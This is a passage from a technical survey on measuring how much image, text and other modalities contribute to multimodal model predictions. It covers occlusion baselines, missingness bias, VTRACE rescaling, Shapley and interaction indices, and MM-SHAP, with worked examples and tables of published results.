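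This formula corrects for how many numbers each patch or token contains, but not for how many patches and tokens there are. If the 576 patches and 12 tokens in the example each contain 768 numbers, every weight is 1 and the image's share by absolute sum is still 55%. If instead each patch has 14 by 14 pixels in three colours, or 588 numbers, and each token has 4,096, the patches keep a weight of 1 while the tokens get 0.14. This raises the image's share to 89% with the same raw attributions.

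The scaling is appropriate only for some attribution methods. Some implementations of occlusion assign the full effect of removing a word to every number in its embedding. Adding these up counts the same effect hundreds of times, and the formula compensates for differences in how many times each effect is counted. But if the attributions already add up to the change in score (completeness), as with integrated gradients, the formula removes two thirds of a three-token word's contribution. Saifullah and colleagues therefore test completeness on the raw attributions.

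### VTRACE: setting the share by masking whole modalities

VTRACE (Yuan et al., September 2026) masks each modality as a whole, so it divides credit between image and text without pooling. It starts from a response that the model has already written, including its reasoning, and keeps that response fixed.

1. For every pair of tokens, estimate how much the earlier one contributes to the later one through the model's attention layers. Before doing this, subtract the average signal of the earlier token's modality, so that the score reflects what distinguishes the token from others of its kind.
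2. Add up direct and indirect contributions. A patch then gets credit for influencing a word in the reasoning that later influenced the answer. This gives each input token $i$ a score $u_i$.
3. Mask the image tokens $I$, the question tokens $T$, and then both, by replacing them with the embedding of a padding token. Each time, record how far the log-probability of the fixed response $y$ falls.
4. Divide the joint drop between the two modalities.
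5. Multiply all image-token scores by one factor, so that the image and text totals match this division.

For a set of masked tokens $S$ in an input $X$, the drop in step 3 is

$$D_S = \log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X \text{ with } S \text{ masked}).$$

Step 4 uses Shapley values with image and text as the two players:

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(D_I + D_{I \cup T} - D_T), \qquad \phi_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(D_T + D_{I \cup T} - D_I).$$

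The image's share is $s = \phi_I / (\phi_I + \phi_T)$, and the factor in step 5 is

$$\lambda = \frac{s}{1-s} \cdot \frac{\sum_{j \in T} u_j}{\sum_{i \in I} u_i}.$$

Suppose the log-probability falls by 3 without the image, by 5 without the question and by 6 without either. Then $\phi_I = 2$ and $\phi_T = 4$, so the image's share is one third. If the image tokens' scores add up to 0.1 and the text tokens' to 0.9, then $\lambda = 0.5 \times 9 = 4.5$. Multiplying the image scores by $\lambda$ raises their total to 0.45, which is a third of the new combined total of 1.35.

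The number of patches no longer affects the share directly, because the image counts as a single player. Someone who wants only the share can skip the token scores and stop at $s$, which takes one run with the full input and three with masked inputs.

But when whole modalities are masked, positive and negative effects can cancel again. In the 576-patch example, if all the effects are additive, masking the whole picture would leave the score unchanged and $\phi_I$ would be 0. VTRACE rescales only when both modalities' contributions and both token totals are positive, and otherwise keeps the original scores. An average over a dataset can therefore mix rescaled and original scores.

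Holding the response fixed also affects the share. If the reasoning says that a ball is white, the model can predict the later answer "white" from that sentence even when the image is masked. The masking test therefore measures the image's effect mainly at the first mention of the colour. The rescaling also uses the probability of the whole response, even when the token scores cover only the final answer.

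### How much the rescaling helps

Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE on six visual reasoning benchmarks, mainly with the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-8B. In the deletion test, they removed tokens in order of attribution, in up to 20 steps, by blurring image patches and replacing question tokens with padding. They plotted the likelihood of the fixed response and measured the area under the curve. A smaller area is better because it means the likelihood fell quickly as they removed the top-ranked tokens. In the insertion test, they started from a fully degraded input and restored tokens in the same order, so a larger area is better.

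With image and text tokens ranked together, VTRACE's average insertion score was 7.1% higher than the best results among seven other methods, and its deletion score was 18.0% lower. It scored best on both correct and incorrect answers. On three other models, it scored best in most comparisons. One exception was InternVL3.5-2B on the MMStar benchmark, where its insertion score was 0.707, against 0.714 for HETA, a method based on gradients and second derivatives.

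Most of the improvement did not come from the rescaling, as Yuan and colleagues' results with individual components removed show.

| Version of VTRACE | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without subtracting the modality average | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Without indirect paths | 0.470 | 0.273 |
| Without rescaling the image scores | 0.602 | 0.200 |

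Leaving out the rescaling worsened the insertion score by 0.008 and the deletion score by 0.013, compared with 0.140 and 0.086 for leaving out the indirect paths. Even without rescaling, VTRACE beat the strongest competing method, which averaged about 0.57 on insertion and 0.22 on deletion. The rescaling made no difference when the test ranked only image tokens, because it doesn't change their order.

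These scores depend only on the order of the tokens, whereas a modality share depends on the size of their attributions. Yuan and colleagues also used MAS, which penalises a mismatch between the attribution removed or restored and the resulting change in likelihood. On the combined ranking, VTRACE improved MAS by 18.4% for insertion and 29.6% for deletion. This result is more relevant to modality shares, but the tests that remove individual components of the method report only the order-based scores, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the rescaling. The evaluation also resembles the method, because both mask inputs and measure the likelihood of the same response. It is therefore better evidence that the ranking predicts the effects of masking than that the share is correct in a wider sense.

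The indirect paths also affect how much credit the image receives before any rescaling. The image got 0.7% of the credit for an answer when only direct contributions were counted, 1.6% with paths of up to two steps, 6.2% with up to eight, and 8.5% with all paths. A share computed from internal signals therefore depends on how far the method traces them, as well as on the pooling rule.

### What to report with a modality share

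Saifullah and colleagues point out that the choice of baselines, groups and aggregation affects both an explanation and the tests of its quality, and that multimodal models require these choices for every modality. To reproduce a modality share, another researcher needs to know:

- the target score, including which answer or words it refers to
- the attribution method, the layer, and the number of steps or samples
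- the baseline for each modality
- what counts as a unit, how many units each modality has, and which tokens the total leaves out, such as formatting tokens or earlier words of the response
- where signed addition stops and absolute values begin
- the pooling rule, any scaling, and what happens when a total is zero or negative
- how the results for individual inputs become an average

Whether we compute shares for each input before averaging, or add up the totals first, can matter as much as the pooling rule. Suppose the image and text totals are 1 and 9 for one input, and 90 and 10 for another. The image's shares are 10% and 90%, which average 50%. Adding up the totals before dividing gives 91 out of 110, or 83%, because the second input has much larger attributions.

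Publishing four totals for each input and modality would let readers try other rules themselves. The totals are the number of units, the signed sum, the absolute sum and the sum of squares. In the 576-patch example, they are 576, 0, 1.152 and 0.0023 for the image, and 12, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.0768 for the text. These eight numbers are enough to calculate every share in the first table except the top-10% count, which requires the individual attributions.

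## Removing input by occlusion, masking or shuffling

Occlusion needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on models whose gradients are out of reach. When Saifullah and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods on document models, occlusion was the most reliable overall, though also one of the slowest. The procedure is still essentially the one that Zeiler and Fergus used when they slid a grey square across photographs:

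1. Run the model on the complete input and record the target score.
2. Choose a region, such as a square of pixels or a few consecutive words.
3. Replace it with something meant to carry no information.
4. Run the model again and subtract the new score from the original one.
5. Restore the region, slide on to the next one, and repeat until every part has had its turn.

### Window size, stride and the number of runs

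Each run replaces one region of the input, called the window, and the stride is the distance from one window to the next. Selvaraju and colleagues tried square windows from 10 to 90 pixels wide and judged 35 pixels a good compromise between a sharp heatmap and a smooth one. For measuring a modality's share, the heatmap's appearance matters less than whether the window is large enough to hide a whole piece of evidence, since a model may still recognise an object with a small hole in it.

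The number of model runs depends largely on the stride. Saifullah and colleagues used a window of 8 tokens with a stride of 4 for text, position and layout, and a window of 16 by 16 pixels with a stride of 8 for the page image. A sequence of 512 tokens and an image of 224 by 224 pixels then require 127 runs for each of the three token inputs and 729 for the image, a total of 1,110. When a model labels every word on a page, each run shows the effect on all the labels, so their explanations can be computed together. On scanned forms with an average of 179 words to label, this was up to 189 times faster than computing them one by one.

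Overlapping windows can also distort a modality share. With these settings, the average pixel falls inside 3.7 windows and the average token inside 2.0. If an image and a text contribute equally and their evidence is spread evenly, summing the effects of all the windows gives the image a 65% share instead of 50%. Windows that don't overlap avoid this problem.

Regions can also follow the outlines of objects. Captum's 2026 tutorial *Image Segment Attribution for Multi-Modal LLMs* explains a sentence that the model Gemma-4 wrote about a photograph of a Volkswagen Beetle. It divides the photograph into either a grid of 20 cells or 14 object-shaped segments, and fills one at a time with a plain colour. Segments are less likely than grid cells to cut an object in two, and 14 of them need only 14 extra runs of the model. The tutorial never changes the prompt, so it produces a heatmap but doesn't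 measure each modality's share of the prediction.

### Removing a whole modality or adding up small parts

A researcher can measure a modality's share by replacing the whole modality at once, which takes one run per modality, or by replacing small parts and adding up the effects. The two methods agree only when the parts contribute independently. Suppose a picture has four patches, and the whole picture and the whole text each contribute 1 point to the target score. The words of the text contribute independently, so their separate effects also add up to 1.

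| How the model uses the four patches | Effect of removing the whole picture | Sum of the four separate effects | Image share, whole | Image share, parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Two show the same sign, and either is enough | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Each shows one digit of a number, and the model needs all four | 1 | 4 | 50% | 80% |

Removing small parts of an image one at a time makes repeated evidence look unimportant, because the model can still use the remaining copies. If the model needs several parts together, removing any one of them eliminates their joint effect, so that effect is counted several times. Removing the whole image avoids both errors, but it lets positive and negative effects within the image cancel, and it gives the model a more unusual input than an image with one patch missing.

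### Modality contributions in medical models

Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025), in *What are You Looking at?*, built a modality score by adding up small parts. They split modality $i$ of each input into $h_i$ parts and mask one part at a time. If $p^k_0$ is the model's output vector for example $k$, and $p^k_{i,l}$ is the output with part $l$ masked, the total effect of the modality over $N$ examples is

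$$D_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{l=1}^{h_i}\sum_{c}\left|p^k_{0,c} - p^k_{i,l,c}\right|, \qquad m_i = \frac{D_i}{\sum_j D_j},$$

where $c$ runs over the entries of the output vector, such as the possible diagnoses, and $m_i$ is the modality share. (They also add a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero.) The formula uses neither the correct answers nor anything inside the model.

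Gapp and colleagues applied it to three tasks. The first was to assign 14 labels to 3,677 chest X-rays, each paired with a written report. They deleted the label names from the reports because these would have given away the answers. The second was to find eye diseases from 16,266 retinal photographs, each with seven facts about the patient, such as age and insulin use. The third was to predict how long 444 patients with head and neck tumours would go without a relapse, using a 3D outline of the tumour and nine clinical facts.

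The image encoder was either a ResNet, which is a convolutional network, or a vision transformer (ViT). The other input went through the language model Llama 2 or a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple feed-forward network. The models with Llama 2 combined the two inputs through cross-attention, and the others used a second MLP. The table lists the models' image shares and performance, along with the performance of models trained on a single input. Performance is on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

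| Task | Model | Image share | Both inputs | Image only | Text or table only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | ViT + Llama 2 | 13% | 0.966 | 0.629 | 0.941 |
| Chest X-ray | ResNet + Llama 2 | 18% | 0.927 | 0.677 | 0.941 |
| Chest X-ray | ResNet + MLP | 59% | 0.892 | 0.677 | 0.921 |
| Chest X-ray | ViT + MLP | 2% | 0.904 | 0.629 | 0.921 |
| Retina | ResNet + MLP | 92% | 0.907 | 0.899 | 0.669 |
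| Retina | ViT + MLP | 67% | 0.798 | 0.724 | 0.669 |
| Tumour | ResNet + MLP | 65% | 0.705 | 0.709 | 0.572 |
| Tumour | ViT + MLP | 0% | 0.605 | 0.678 | 0.572 |

Gapp and colleagues report two unimodal collapses, both in the ViT + MLP design. It made almost no use of the image on chest X-rays and none on tumours. They also describe the ResNet + MLP model for retinal photographs, where the image contributed 92%, as tending towards collapse.

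The tumour result is the most convincing. Masking an eighth of the scan at a time had no measurable effect on the output, so the scan's measured contribution is zero however the parts are weighted. With both inputs the model scored 0.605, well below the 0.678 of the same kind of image encoder alone, as one would expect if it had ignored the scan, its better source.

Gapp and colleagues also observe that the modality with the larger share tends to work better alone, though they don't regard this as a validation. The tumour collapse is one exception. The ResNet + MLP model for chest X-rays is another, since the image has a 59% share although the text alone gives much better predictions.

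That 59% is also doubtful because it depends on how finely the inputs are divided. It comes from splitting each X-ray into 196 patches and each report into single words. In an appendix, Gapp and colleagues measured the same model with 36 combinations of image and text divisions. When both inputs had 16 parts, the image's share was 24%, so the dominant modality changed with the same model and data. In the main text, they warn that very small patches would understate the image's share and expect larger ones to make little difference. But in the appendix, finer patches mostly raised the image's share, and finer divisions of the text lowered the text's share. Repetition in the reports would explain the drop in the text's share, since a model can do without one word if the next sentence makes the same point. The image's share may have risen partly because small disturbances add up over many patches.

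They recommend dividing every modality into the same number of parts, half the maximum for the modality that allows the fewest. The retinal data has seven facts per patient, so each modality would get three or four parts. The 92% in the table was measured with 240 image patches and only seven facts, so it needs a second measurement before anyone treats it as a near-collapse.

Because the share adds up effects over all the labels, it measures how far an input moves the whole output, including diagnoses that were never in question. This can differ from the input's contribution to the diagnosis that the model made. In one X-ray of a patient with a catheter, the patch with the largest effect on the correct label, "support devices", had the smallest average effect over all 14 labels. The word "catheter" in the report showed the same pattern.

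### What to put in place of the missing input

A standard image model needs a value for every pixel, so masked pixels have to be replaced with something. Gapp and colleagues replaced them with the average colour of the same image, and replaced numerical data with the dataset average. The common replacements all have drawbacks.

| Replacement | Reason to use it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Black pixels | Simple and repeatable | Creates hard edges, and changes nothing where the picture is already black |
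| Average colour | Changes brightness less | The outline of the patch stays visible |
| Blur | Keeps natural colours | Large shapes and colours survive |
| Noise | Avoids a flat surface that looks like an object | Adds a texture that real pictures rarely have |
| Mask token | Many text models met it in pretraining | The model may never have met it in its current task |
| Zero embedding | Available for any kind of token | Normally matches no real word |
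| Silence | Occurs in real recordings | A pause can be evidence, for example that no one is speaking |
| Real input from another example | Realistic by itself | May not fit the other modality, and brings evidence of its own |

Whether blurring an image removes the information a model needs depends on the question. A blurred photograph of a red bus still shows a large red shape, so a model can still answer "What colour is the bus?", and the measured contribution of the image will be close to zero. If the question is about the number on the front of the bus, the same blur removes everything useful. Noise has been popular because, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), random pixels are less likely than a grey square to introduce a new feature by accident.

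The Perceptual Score replaces an input with the same modality's input from another example, so the replacement is a natural photograph or sentence. But the image and text may make no sense together, as when a question about a bus comes with a picture of a kitchen.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that replacing input with an average colour or any other fixed value can still leave information behind, because a model can respond to the pattern of the masked areas.

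### When the model reacts to an unfamiliar input

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph, and a ResNet changed its prediction to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. The black squares make the photograph look a little like a crossword. Across many images with half of their area blacked out, the network's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze" and "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first.

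This undermines any attribution that relies on such patches. Jain, Salman and colleagues tested LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many partly masked copies of an image. They ran it with eight fill colours and compared the regions it ranked highest. For the ResNet, explanations made with two different colours agreed barely more often than random ones would.

The damage from masking distorts modality shares more if it affects only one modality. Suppose an image and a text each contribute 1 point to a score, but each black patch lowers the score by an extra 0.1, whatever it covers. Summed over 16 patches, the image's measured contribution rises to 2.6 points and its share from 50% to 72%.

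A vision transformer can avoid this problem because it processes an image as a set of patches and can skip some of them. With patches skipped, a transformer's prediction mostly stayed the same or changed to a related class. Training a ResNet on images with half of the patches blacked out also reduced the problem.

Not every transformer is safe, however. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe one that detected brain tumours in complete scans but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked inputs, $q$, and on complete ones, $p$:

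$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

If a model predicts "tumour" for half of the complete scans but only a tenth of the masked ones, the value is 0.37. If the proportion doesn't change, the value is 0. Some of the shift may be legitimate, since random patches will hide some tumours. But the bias persisted when Sridhar and colleagues avoided masking the central area, where tumours are most likely to be.

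Their remedy is a linear correction of the model's logits, fitted so that the prediction for a masked input matches the one for the complete input. It was often as good as retraining the model, and it needs no access to the model's internals. But because the correction is fitted to restore the original prediction even when the mask has hidden the decisive evidence, it may shrink a modality's real contribution along with the bias.

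### Why unfamiliarity matters

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that, for a given trained model, the cause of a change in output is clear because the experimenter replaced part of the input. A model trained on such inputs would be a different model. They therefore find too weak the usual objection to unfamiliar inputs, which is that nobody can tell whether the score fell because information was missing or because the input looked odd.

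Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. But a model's response to an input unlike anything in training depends largely on other things, such as the random weights it started with. They imagine a model that learns to label single words as positive or negative, and an experimenter who replaces the word with a mask token. The model has never had to label a mask token, so its answer is more or less arbitrary. Suppose two training runs produce models that both give "excellent" a 95% probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 50% and the other 90%. The word's measured importance is then 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about "excellent".

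This version of the argument applies especially to modality shares. If the training data included the text replacement but not the image replacement, the text's measured share reflects what the model learned, while the image's share partly reflects chance.

Hase and colleagues then compared five ways of removing words. They trained ten copies each of two text models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two classification tasks, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, and recorded the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they replaced words with the mask token or blocked the model's attention to them. Replacing words with zero embeddings lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than using the mask token. Deleting the words, which shortens the text, lowered it by up to 5 points more than blocking attention. The fifth method, averaging the model's predictions over plausible substitutes proposed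 by a language model, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

Training on masked examples helped far more. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training example with most of its words removed and the label unchanged. Accuracy on masked inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, the differences between the replacements almost vanished, and accuracy on normal inputs fell by only 0.7 points on average. This is good advice for anyone about to train a model they will want to explain later, but retraining can't explain a model already in use, because the retrained model may rely on its inputs differently.

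### Choosing the replacement that disturbs the model least

Saifullah and colleagues extended this comparison to several modalities, for use with models they had already trained. Their procedure tries every combination of replacements:

1. List candidate replacements for each modality, such as a mask token, a padding token or a zero embedding for text, and an average or random image for the page.
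2. For every combination, replace 10%, 25%, 40% and 80% of the words and patches at random, three times each, and measure the model's performance.
3. For each candidate, average the performance over all the combinations that contain it.
4. In each modality, keep the candidate with the smallest average loss.

For LayoutLMv3, which reads a page's text, layout and image, this selected the mask token for text, the zero embedding for spatial position and the average image for the page image.

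The procedure assumes, as Saifullah and colleagues state, that if one candidate replacement hurts performance more than another, the extra damage probably comes from unfamiliarity, since all the candidates remove information. This holds only if they remove equal amounts. A replacement that changed nothing would cause no loss and would always be chosen. A light blur changes little, so adding one to the candidates could make the image look unimportant because most of it was still there.

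The results of Hase and colleagues support the same conclusion. Plausible substitute words should be closer to a model's training data than a mask token, yet they did the most harm, probably because they carry meaning. For example, replacing "dull" with "brilliant" in a film review gives an ordinary sentence with the opposite label. A replacement can therefore cause a large loss even though it looks natural, or a small loss because it leaks information about the original input.

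Choosing the replacement for each modality separately can also miss the best combination. Suppose accuracy falls by 6 points with a mask token and an average image, 5 with a mask token and a random image, 4 with a padding token and an average image, and 12 with a padding token and a random image. On average, accuracy falls less with the mask token than with the padding token, and less with the average image than with the random image. The procedure therefore selects the mask token and the average image, even though two other combinations reduce accuracy less.

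The procedure is still useful for rejecting candidates that clearly confuse a model. It would be safer with a second test to check that the replacement removes the information. For example, one could train a small classifier on the replaced inputs alone. If it predicts the answers better than chance, some of the information remains.

### Realistic replacements from diffusion models

Counterfactual Modality Attribution, the method of Hasić and colleagues, generates a replacement for each input. It uses diffusion models, which learn to turn noise or masked text back into realistic data. One model edits the image and another writes new sentences or record lines for the text. The method scores these candidates with the classifier under study and gives priority to those that make the original prediction less likely. It accepts a candidate if the predicted class changes and stays changed after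 several rounds of adding noise to the edited image and reconstructing it. It then gives priority to the accepted candidates closest to the original.

The edits can be small and natural. On chest X-rays with reports, they changed the prediction for 98.5% of inputs while leaving the images structurally very similar. Unlike a grey patch, they also show a reader which change would have altered the decision. The method obtains a modality score by running the classifier on all four combinations of original or edited image with original or edited text.

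Even when each part is realistic, the combination may not be. For example, an edited X-ray that no longer shows a collapsed lung may be paired with a report that describes one. Hasić and colleagues evaluate these combinations as they are, without assuming that the parts match.

The search also affects the share. It looks for a change that flips the prediction, so the score measures the distance to one chosen alternative and reveals little about the effect of removing an input. The search can change one modality or both. If it flips the prediction by editing only the image, the original and "replaced" texts are identical, so the text gets 0%, even if a different sentence would also have flipped the prediction. Hasić and colleagues also point out that the classifier guides both the proposal and the selection of text edits, but only the selection of image edits.

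Generating the replacements takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor, or about 12 to 20 hours for a thousand inputs. The method therefore suits an audit of selected cases better than routine monitoring.

### Whether the results survive a change of replacement

Since no replacement is neutral, a practical test is to repeat the measurement with several. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) did this for a robot-control model on 30 simulated tasks. The model receives two camera views, the position of the robot's body and a written instruction. Kim and Park split each task into three to six phases and estimated how much each input in each phase contributed to completing the task. They did this four times, each time replacing the camera images with something different: an average image, a uniform grey, a blurred version of the current view, or noise.

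The rankings were fairly stable across the four replacements. The rank correlation between any two was 0.73 to 0.82, and the three most important combinations of input and phase overlapped by 86–93%. Some of the disagreement is probably sampling error, because in simulated problems with known answers, the same number of samples gave rank correlations with the truth above 0.89 but below 1.

The test tried the four alternatives only on the cameras. Kim and Park describe just one replacement for the body position, its average, and one for the instruction, an empty text. The test therefore doesn't show whether the instruction would keep its rank if a mask token or an unrelated instruction replaced it. The agreement also contrasts with what Jain, Salman and colleagues found for fill colours in a ResNet. Replacing a whole camera view may be less sensitive to the choice of replacement than blacking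 out scattered patches, but the models and tasks differ too much to be sure.

Kim and Park rely on the rankings, not the sizes of the contributions, which did depend on the replacement. The camera could rank above the instruction under two different replacements and still have a share of 55% with one and 95% with the other.

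## Dividing credit when modalities act together

An image and a text can together have an effect that neither has alone. Even a perfect replacement for missing input doesn't determine which of them should get the credit for that effect. Three toy models show the problem, each computing a score from an image feature $a$ and a text feature $b$. Both features are 0 at the baseline and 1 in the actual input, and the score rises from 0 to 1 in every model.

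- The additive model, $0.5a + 0.5b$, gets half of its score from each modality.
- The redundant model, $\min(1, a + b)$, needs only one of the two modalities, and it doesn't matter which.
- The joint model, $a \times b$, needs both.

| Method (image, text) | Additive | Redundant | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Removing one modality | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
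| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Main effects, then interaction | 0.5, 0.5, then 0 | 1, 1, then −1 | 0, 0, then +1 |

The redundant model is Shrikumar and colleagues' example of saturation, in which both the gradients and the removal effects are zero. In the joint model, removing either modality reduces the score to zero, so the two attributions add up to 2, twice the output. Converting these numbers to shares hides the difference between the additive and joint models, which both come out at 50/50, and leaves the redundant model's shares undefined.

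Integrated gradients and Shapley values add up to the correct total in every case, but they can't distinguish the three models. Among the methods in the table that account for the score exactly once, only the one with a separate interaction term can distinguish them. Unnormalised removal effects contain the same information. Their totals are 1, 0 and 2, and subtracting the actual rise of 1 from each gives the interactions, which are 0, −1 and +1.

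### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of players who cooperate. In a model, the players are parts of the input. A coalition is a subset of parts that stay intact while the baseline replaces the rest, and $v(S)$ is the target score for coalition $S$. Starting from the baseline, one restores the parts in some order and credits each part with the change in score that it causes. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

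$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ parts, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before part $i$. An image $I$ and a text $T$ have only two orders, so each weight is one half:

$$\phi_I = \tfrac12\big[v(I) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(I,T) - v(T)\big].$$

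The text's value follows by exchanging $I$ and $T$.

Suppose the score is 1 with neither input, 3 with only the image, 2 with only the text and 8 with both. The image adds 2 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. The text adds 1 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its value is 3. The two values sum to 7, which is the full rise from 1 to 8.

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing credit that has all four properties listed in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019). Efficiency is another name for completeness. Symmetry gives interchangeable parts equal credit. The dummy property gives no credit to a part that never changes the score. Linearity means that if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

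Efficiency and symmetry alone explain the row of identical results in the table. In all three toy models, the two features are interchangeable and the total is 1, so any method that satisfies efficiency and symmetry must assign 0.5 to each feature.

Three modalities have only eight coalitions, so it is practical to run them all. Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran all eight in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, using a version of Qwen3-Omni that they had adapted to predict brain activity in people watching films. The model receives video, audio and a transcript. To remove a modality, they replaced its embeddings with a mean embedding and kept the number and timing of the tokens. The score $v$ was the accuracy of the predictions.

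Video contributed 72.5% of the accuracy in the early visual cortex, and audio contributed 72.9% in the auditory cortex, which fits what neuroscientists know about these areas. In the lateral temporal cortex, audio contributed 60.3% and text 12.5%. These two figures are harder to interpret because a transcript repeats words that are also in the soundtrack. Some of the text's 12.5% may be credit for information that is also in the audio, and Shapley values don't measure how much.

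### Main effects and interaction

The Shapley–Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues keeps the joint effect separate. For two modalities it has three terms. Two of them are main effects, which measure what each modality adds to the baseline by itself: $\Phi_I = v(I) - v(\emptyset)$ for the image and $\Phi_T = v(T) - v(\emptyset)$ for the text. The third is the interaction, the difference between what the image adds when the text is present and what it adds alone:

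$$\Phi_{IT} = \big[v(I,T) - v(T)\big] - \big[v(I) - v(\emptyset)\big].$$

The three terms add up to the total change in score. In the example with scores of 1, 3, 2 and 8, the main effects are 2 for the image and 1 for the text, and the interaction is 4. As Hasić and colleagues point out, each modality's Shapley value is its main effect plus half the interaction. Here that gives 2 + 2 = 4 for the image and 1 + 2 = 3 for the text. A reader who sees only the resulting 57/43 split can't tell that more than half of the change needs both inputs.

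The split needs no extra runs of the model beyond the four used for the Shapley values. Like them, it depends on the baseline, and it depends even more on the choice of target score. Suppose the image and the text each add 4 to the log-odds of an answer, starting from −2. The log-odds are then 2 with one input and 6 with both, so the interaction is zero. The probabilities are 0.119 with neither, 0.881 with one and 0.998 with both, so the interaction in probability is −0.645. If the log-odds start from −6 instead, it is +0.645. The same additive model can therefore look redundant or synergistic, depending on where its probabilities lie on the logistic curve.

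*Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) avoids a version of this problem by measuring interactions on the logarithm of the risk, which is its models' raw output. The models predict the survival of patients with a type of brain tumour from tissue images and gene activity. Converting the logarithm to the risk itself would multiply the two modalities' effects together and create an interaction that the network hadn't learned. On the logarithm, the effects were nearly additive. The paper interprets negative interactions as redundancy between the modalities, but the example with probabilities shows that a ceiling on the score can also produce them.

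With more than two modalities, researchers have to decide how to credit effects that need three or more inputs at once. Dhamdhere and colleagues set a maximum size for the groups that get their own term. If the maximum is two, the credit for all larger interactions goes to the pairs. For a score that is the product of three features, all equal to 1, the main effects are zero and each of the three pairs gets one third.

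An older method, the Shapley interaction index, gives each pair one half in this case, so the pairs alone add up to 1.5 although the score is 1. *Faith-Shap* (2022) calls this failure of efficiency a critical caveat of the index. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that the index can exaggerate interactions or give them a seemingly wrong sign.

### MM-SHAP: Shapley values for words and patches

In MM-SHAP, the method of Parcalabescu and Frank, the players are single words and image patches.

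1. Divide the image into about as many patches as the text has tokens.
2. Draw random coalitions of words and patches. For $p$ maskable tokens, the method uses $2p + 1$ coalitions.
3. For each coalition, replace the missing words with mask tokens, set the missing patches to zero, and run the model.
4. Estimate each token's Shapley value from the resulting scores.
5. Add up the absolute values within each modality.
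6. Divide each modality's sum by the total of both.
7. Average these shares over the dataset.

A typical caption and its image from the MSCOCO photograph collection have about 40 tokens to mask in total. That makes over a trillion possible coalitions, of which MM-SHAP samples 81. On Parcalabescu and Frank's graphics card, one image and caption took 2 seconds with the model ALBEF and 15 with LXMERT. They used ten times as many coalitions for the individual examples they illustrated, but judged this unnecessary for dataset averages because the sampling errors would cancel. Errors in signed values would cancel, but step 5 makes every error positive before the averaging. With equal numbers of words and patches, these errors pull the shares towards 50%.

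The choice of players also affects how MM-SHAP divides a joint effect. Suppose a model produces a score only when one particular image patch and three particular words are all present. The four parts are interchangeable, so each gets a quarter of the credit, and the image's share is 25%. If the players were the whole image and the whole text, each would get 50%. Neither answer is wrong, but phrasing the same question in more words can raise the text's share only when the players are individual patches and words.

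Parcalabescu and Frank applied the method in 2022 to six models: CLIP, LXMERT and four versions of ALBEF fine-tuned for different tasks. The task was to predict whether a caption matched a picture. The last two columns are for VALSE, a benchmark that pairs each correct caption with a copy in which one phrase is wrong. Ranking accuracy is how often a model gave the correct caption the higher score.

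| Model | Text share, matching MSCOCO captions | Text share, random MSCOCO captions | Text share, correct VALSE captions | Ranking accuracy, VALSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.3% | 52.9% | 50.7% | 64.0% |
| LXMERT | 35.5% | 62.8% | 41.9% | 59.6% |
| ALBEF, image retrieval (MSCOCO) | 63.4% | 54.3% | 60.9% | 73.6% |
| ALBEF, image retrieval (Flickr30k) | 61.1% | 56.6% | 60.6% | 72.1% |
| ALBEF, locating objects | 56.6% | 58.9% | 56.0% | 66.0% |
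| ALBEF, question answering | 64.1% | 62.8% | 62.4% | 50.7% |

They concluded that CLIP is balanced, LXMERT leans towards the image and ALBEF leans towards the text, which contradicted earlier reports that all models favour the same modality. The disagreement over LXMERT came from different tasks and measurements. These labels hold when the captions match the images. With random captions, LXMERT's text share equals that of the most text-heavy ALBEF version. Fine-tuning alone can also move the share by several points, as the four ALBEF versions show.

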